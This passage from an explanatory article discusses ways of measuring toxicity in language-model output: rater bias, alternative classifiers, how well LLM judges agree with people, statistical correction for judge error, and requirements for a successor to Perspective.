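A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs statistically account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found these posts. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, so balancing a panel by race may not balance its beliefs.

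More conservative participants also tended to find the posts in African-American English more offensive. Because they weren't more lenient about every kind of post, a single adjustment for strict or lenient raters would not reconcile the two sides' ratings. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who endorsed racist beliefs.

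In a follow-up study that imitated how researchers usually label data, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. People who endorsed racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, although some other associations were no longer statistically significant.

Human ratings also depend on how the question is worded. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of a group, such as women, had rated for themselves. Other people estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic, and their estimates were systematically too low. Asking women "Is this toxic to you?" will therefore tend to produce higher toxicity figures than asking other people "Would women find this toxic?"

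### One average or several

Most researchers average the ratings or take a majority vote. Suppose half of group A and half of group B call one text toxic, while 90% of group A and 10% of group B call another toxic. On a panel drawn equally from both groups, both texts average 0.5, even though only the second divides the groups. The second text averages 0.66 if group A makes up 70% of the panel and 0.34 if it makes up 30%, so it counts as toxic at the usual threshold only in the first case.

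Averaging raters' scores is reasonable when researchers want to know how a particular population would react and can recruit a panel that resembles it. Averaging also reduces noise. If a text divides people evenly, the average of five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 raters. Few experiments report each group separately because doing so requires enough raters in every group.

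Raters don't have to agree on every text for researchers to compare two steering methods. If each group of raters finds method A's output less toxic than method B's, the ranking holds however the researchers weight the groups. An average would hide any disagreement between groups about which method is better.

### Four candidates

Hartmann and colleagues assessed the main alternatives on how each defines toxicity and whether researchers can keep using the same version. They worked from documentation and didn't test accuracy, so the last column also draws on other studies.

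| Candidate | Definition used | Can the version be fixed? | Languages | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's | Yes, researchers can keep a copy | 7 | Rates text as less toxic than people do |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 fixed categories | No, OpenAI can change the model behind the name | Not given by Hartmann and colleagues | Not tested by Hartmann and colleagues |
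| Open-weight guard models | A policy that the researcher writes | Yes, if the researcher also records the policy | Depends on the model | Reviewers would have kept most of the web text they flagged |
| LLM judges | A prompt that the researcher writes | Only with open weights or a dated version | Depends on the model | Ranges from poor to good |

Detoxify is the easiest replacement because detoxification researchers already use it. But it is closely related to Perspective, so it shares many of the same weaknesses. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, so a complaint about mosquito bites could get a high score if it contains a swear word. It also supports far fewer languages than Perspective, which supports 18. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tested models in 17 languages, chosen because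 Perspective supported them, and Detoxify couldn't score most of those results.

OpenAI's endpoint is free, like Perspective, but using it would again make researchers depend on one company. Researchers call it through a name that always points to the latest model, so results from different years might again not be comparable.

Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text. The policy could cover only insults, threats and slurs, or also polite statements that treat a group as inferior. A broader policy could help catch the veiled prejudice that older classifiers miss, but two teams using the same guard model with different policies would measure different things. Guard models also usually target unsafe content in general, but Jain and colleagues concluded that toxicity and safety need separate solutions.

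Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed, citable version and documentation of what it measures and where that measurement stops being valid.

### How well do LLM judges match people?

De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models as judges on *RTP-LX*, a multilingual set of about 1,000 prompts. Professionals translated some of the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written by hand to draw out culture-specific toxicity. The models' accuracy was generally acceptable, but their agreement with people on overall toxicity was low, which can happen when most prompts belong to one class. The models had particular difficulty with subtle harm, such as microaggressions and bias.

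Results for English are more encouraging. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) had two small models rate the English part of RTP-LX from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1-nano's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and Gemma3-4B's at 0.72. They chose Gemma to rate more than 4 million social media posts, for a total of $20.52. They avoided Perspective and Detoxify, whose scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, because they needed to measure how toxic it was.

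That difference also affects the most thorough recent comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected 15 human ratings, from 1 to 7, for each of 521 sentences of varying toxicity. They combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judges. On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Detoxify's mean rating was 1.03 points below the human mean, and Perspective's was 0.82 points below.

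The judges clearly matched these ratings better, but the comparison puts the classifiers at a disadvantage. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores to the 7-point scale, so a score of 0.05 became 1.3. People might rate a mildly rude sentence 2.5, while a classifier gives it a low score because it correctly estimates that few readers would call it toxic. Another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote the sentences, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters, so the results may not apply to the worst output of a base model.

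In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three researchers and eight language models labelled the same 766 Reddit posts, using the same instructions and Perspective's definition of toxicity. The researchers labelled 14.6% of the posts toxic. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the toxicity rate that each model's labels would give.

| Judge | Precision | Share of toxic posts caught | Share of all posts flagged |
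|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 29% |

With the same definition and prompt, changing the model could make the measured rate of toxicity in these posts half or twice the rate people found. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the human rate partly because the 24 toxic posts it missed mostly offset the 32 harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Many of the missed posts were sarcastic or mildly derisive, and many of the wrongly flagged ones strongly criticized AI products.

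### Scales, prompts and models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points out of a possible 6. On a 0-to-1 scale, that would be 0.155, more than twice the drop in average Detoxify score that steering attention heads produced in LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen prompts. Most of the shifts they found were much smaller.

The main problem was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Its midpoint, zero, looks like "neutral", so a judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 when the correct rating is −3. Longer prompts that explained each value reduced this overrating and cut the average error across all scales from 0.21 points to 0.12.

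No model was consistently the best. Six of the ten ranked first under at least one combination of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 ranked first under four combinations but ninth under two others. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the error by 35%, so a small panel of models is a safer choice than the winner of any one comparison.

### Is agreement with people enough?

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have adopted LLM judges faster than they have tested whether the judges measure the right thing. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but they often collect those ratings with vague or inconsistent instructions. In one widely used test of summaries, the original raters had a definition of fluency. Of three later papers that used the test to validate LLM judges, one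 left out the definition and another used a different one. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges apply a different meaning of a criterion from the one defined in the prompt.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify going back to older classifiers, because Perspective became a standard with similar gaps in its validation. It does limit what we can conclude from a good result. GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with the three researchers on Zhang's team shows that it applies Perspective's definition much as they do. That leaves open whether the definition captures what makes people leave a discussion and whether other readers would agree with the researchers.

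Amin and colleagues suggest asking a language model what share of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than whether the comment is toxic. For women, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This is useful when researchers can afford only a few raters, but an average of so few ratings is imprecise. If a comment divides women evenly, the average of four ratings has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, which have left less text for the models to learn from.

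### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can use an imperfect judge if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. They need people to label a random sample of the texts, which gives the judge's detection rate *d* (the share of toxic texts it flags) and its false-positive rate *f* (the share of harmless texts it flags). If a share π of all texts is toxic, the judge will flag a share *q* = *d*π + *f*(1 − π). Solving for π gives

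$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 3% of a model's continuations, the true toxicity rate is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 continuations, the judge flags 300, of which about 103 are toxic and 197 are harmless.

When toxicity is low, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Corrected toxicity |
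|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3% | 0% |

The estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the judge's false-positive rate than in its detection rate, because harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 77 to 1 in this example. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, while an error of ten points in the detection rate barely changes it.

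Estimating a false-positive rate this precisely takes many labels. With 100 harmless texts, an estimate of 2% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the one-point difference between *q* and *f*. With 1,000 texts, the standard error is still 0.44 points.

Zhang and colleagues used this correction on their Reddit data. In communities that discuss AI in general, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 12 of 384 sampled posts (3.1%), and people marked 7 (1.8%) as toxic. Their error counts imply that the model wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless posts there, but 9% in communities devoted to arguing about AI. Across the whole collection, the model flagged 4.4% of posts in the general communities, which the correction lowers to 3.7%. But the 1.9% is based on only seven mistakes, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.8%, which would put the corrected toxicity rate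 anywhere from 5% down to 1%.

Using one false-positive rate for both kinds of community would have made the estimates worse. The overall rate was 4.9%, which would give a negative estimate of toxicity in the general communities. Researchers who compare a steered model with an untreated one risk the same error, because steering also changes the harmless text. They should measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

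### What a noisy judge can guarantee

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use these error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the true rate were exactly at the limit α, the judge would flag a share α′ = *f* + (*d* − *f*)α. The model passes only if the judge flags less than

$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2 d(1-d)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

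Here *n*_J is the number of texts the judge labels, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of toxic and harmless texts in the human sample. The three terms under the root represent uncertainty in the flagged share, the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The factor 1.645 sets a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail.

In the earlier example, the judge scored 10,000 texts, 1,000 texts had human labels, and the limit was 2%. The judge would flag 3.56% of texts from a model exactly at the limit. If researchers treated the judge's error rates as exactly known, the cutoff would be 3.26%, and a model with 3% of its texts flagged would pass. Allowing for uncertainty in those rates lowers the cutoff to 2.70%, so the same model doesn't pass. Most of the drop comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

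The test guarantees that a model with a failure rate at or above the limit will pass no more than about 5% of the time, however poor the judge. This guarantee is approximate because the proof adds an error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare, as they usually are after detoxification. One of their main simulations sets the limit at 25%. The test also treats the human labels as correct, and Feng and colleagues leave subjective tasks, where raters disagree, to future work.

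Using a judge doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In the example, the corrected estimate of 1.3% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the researchers used only their 1,000 human-labeled texts and counted the toxic ones, the standard error would be under 0.4 points. With the same detection rate, the judge would help only if its false-positive rate were below about 0.6%. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative that uses the judge's labels to reduce the noise in an estimate from human labels, usually did better than the new test in Feng's experiments.

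### Comparing a text with its original

A score for programs that rewrite toxic sentences can take the original sentence into account. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of 20 rewriting systems in nine languages, with 100 toxic sentences per language. The usual toxicity score is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. They also gave the classifier the original sentence and a human rewrite. Under their new score, a system gets zero if the classifier rates its rewrite as more toxic than the original, and full marks if the classifier rates it as at least as harmless as the human rewrite.

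The new score, which measures the change in toxicity from the original to the rewrite, matched human ratings better than the old one in every language but English. One likely reason is that the raters also compared the two, choosing which was more toxic. Measuring the change also cancels out some of a classifier's errors. If the classifier scores every sentence about a certain group too high, it raises both scores by the same amount.

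In every language except Chinese, at least one LLM judge matched people's toxicity ratings better than the new score did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did best in five languages after being fine-tuned on human ratings. It was trained on outputs from 14 of the systems and tested on outputs from the other six, but all 20 had rewritten the same sentences, so it might do less well on new sentences. Even so, researchers could store a model like this and use the same version for years.

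Researchers could show a judge or a person the steered continuation of a prompt alongside the untreated model's continuation, since there is no original text to compare it with.

### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance. They want several tools with narrower definitions instead of one general toxicity score. Each tool should have numbered versions that researchers can cite, and its maintainers should state what it measures and publish its accuracy for every language. Its scores should show how much people agree about a text, which Perspective's didn't reliably do.

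A replacement should also use information about who is speaking, who they are speaking about and what came before, so that it can distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack. If that information is missing, it should report that instead of scoring the text as though context didn't matter.

The governance requirements aim to keep the tool independent of any one company and of the models it evaluates. A separate test of factual answers by Vaugrante and Hagendorff may show why this matters. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes as a judge came from accepting wrong answers written by another Gemini model. Hartmann and colleagues also call for outside audits, open data and weights, and a definition of toxicity developed with the people most affected by abuse. Where groups disagree, the maintainers should record the disagreement instead of averaging the groups' judgments.

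Some of these arrangements already exist elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group, gives each test in its evaluation software a version number and raises that number after any change that would affect results. Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

Hartmann and colleagues concede that privacy and funding are serious obstacles. A tool that uses context needs data about authors, their targets and their earlier conversations, and publishing raters' demographics exposes the raters too. The people most at risk from a leak are often those the tool is meant to protect. Language keeps changing, so somebody has to keep testing and updating the tool, but research grants usually end before that work does. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but they suggest that three academic associations, for computing, language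 technology and communication research, set up a permanent working group with its own funding.
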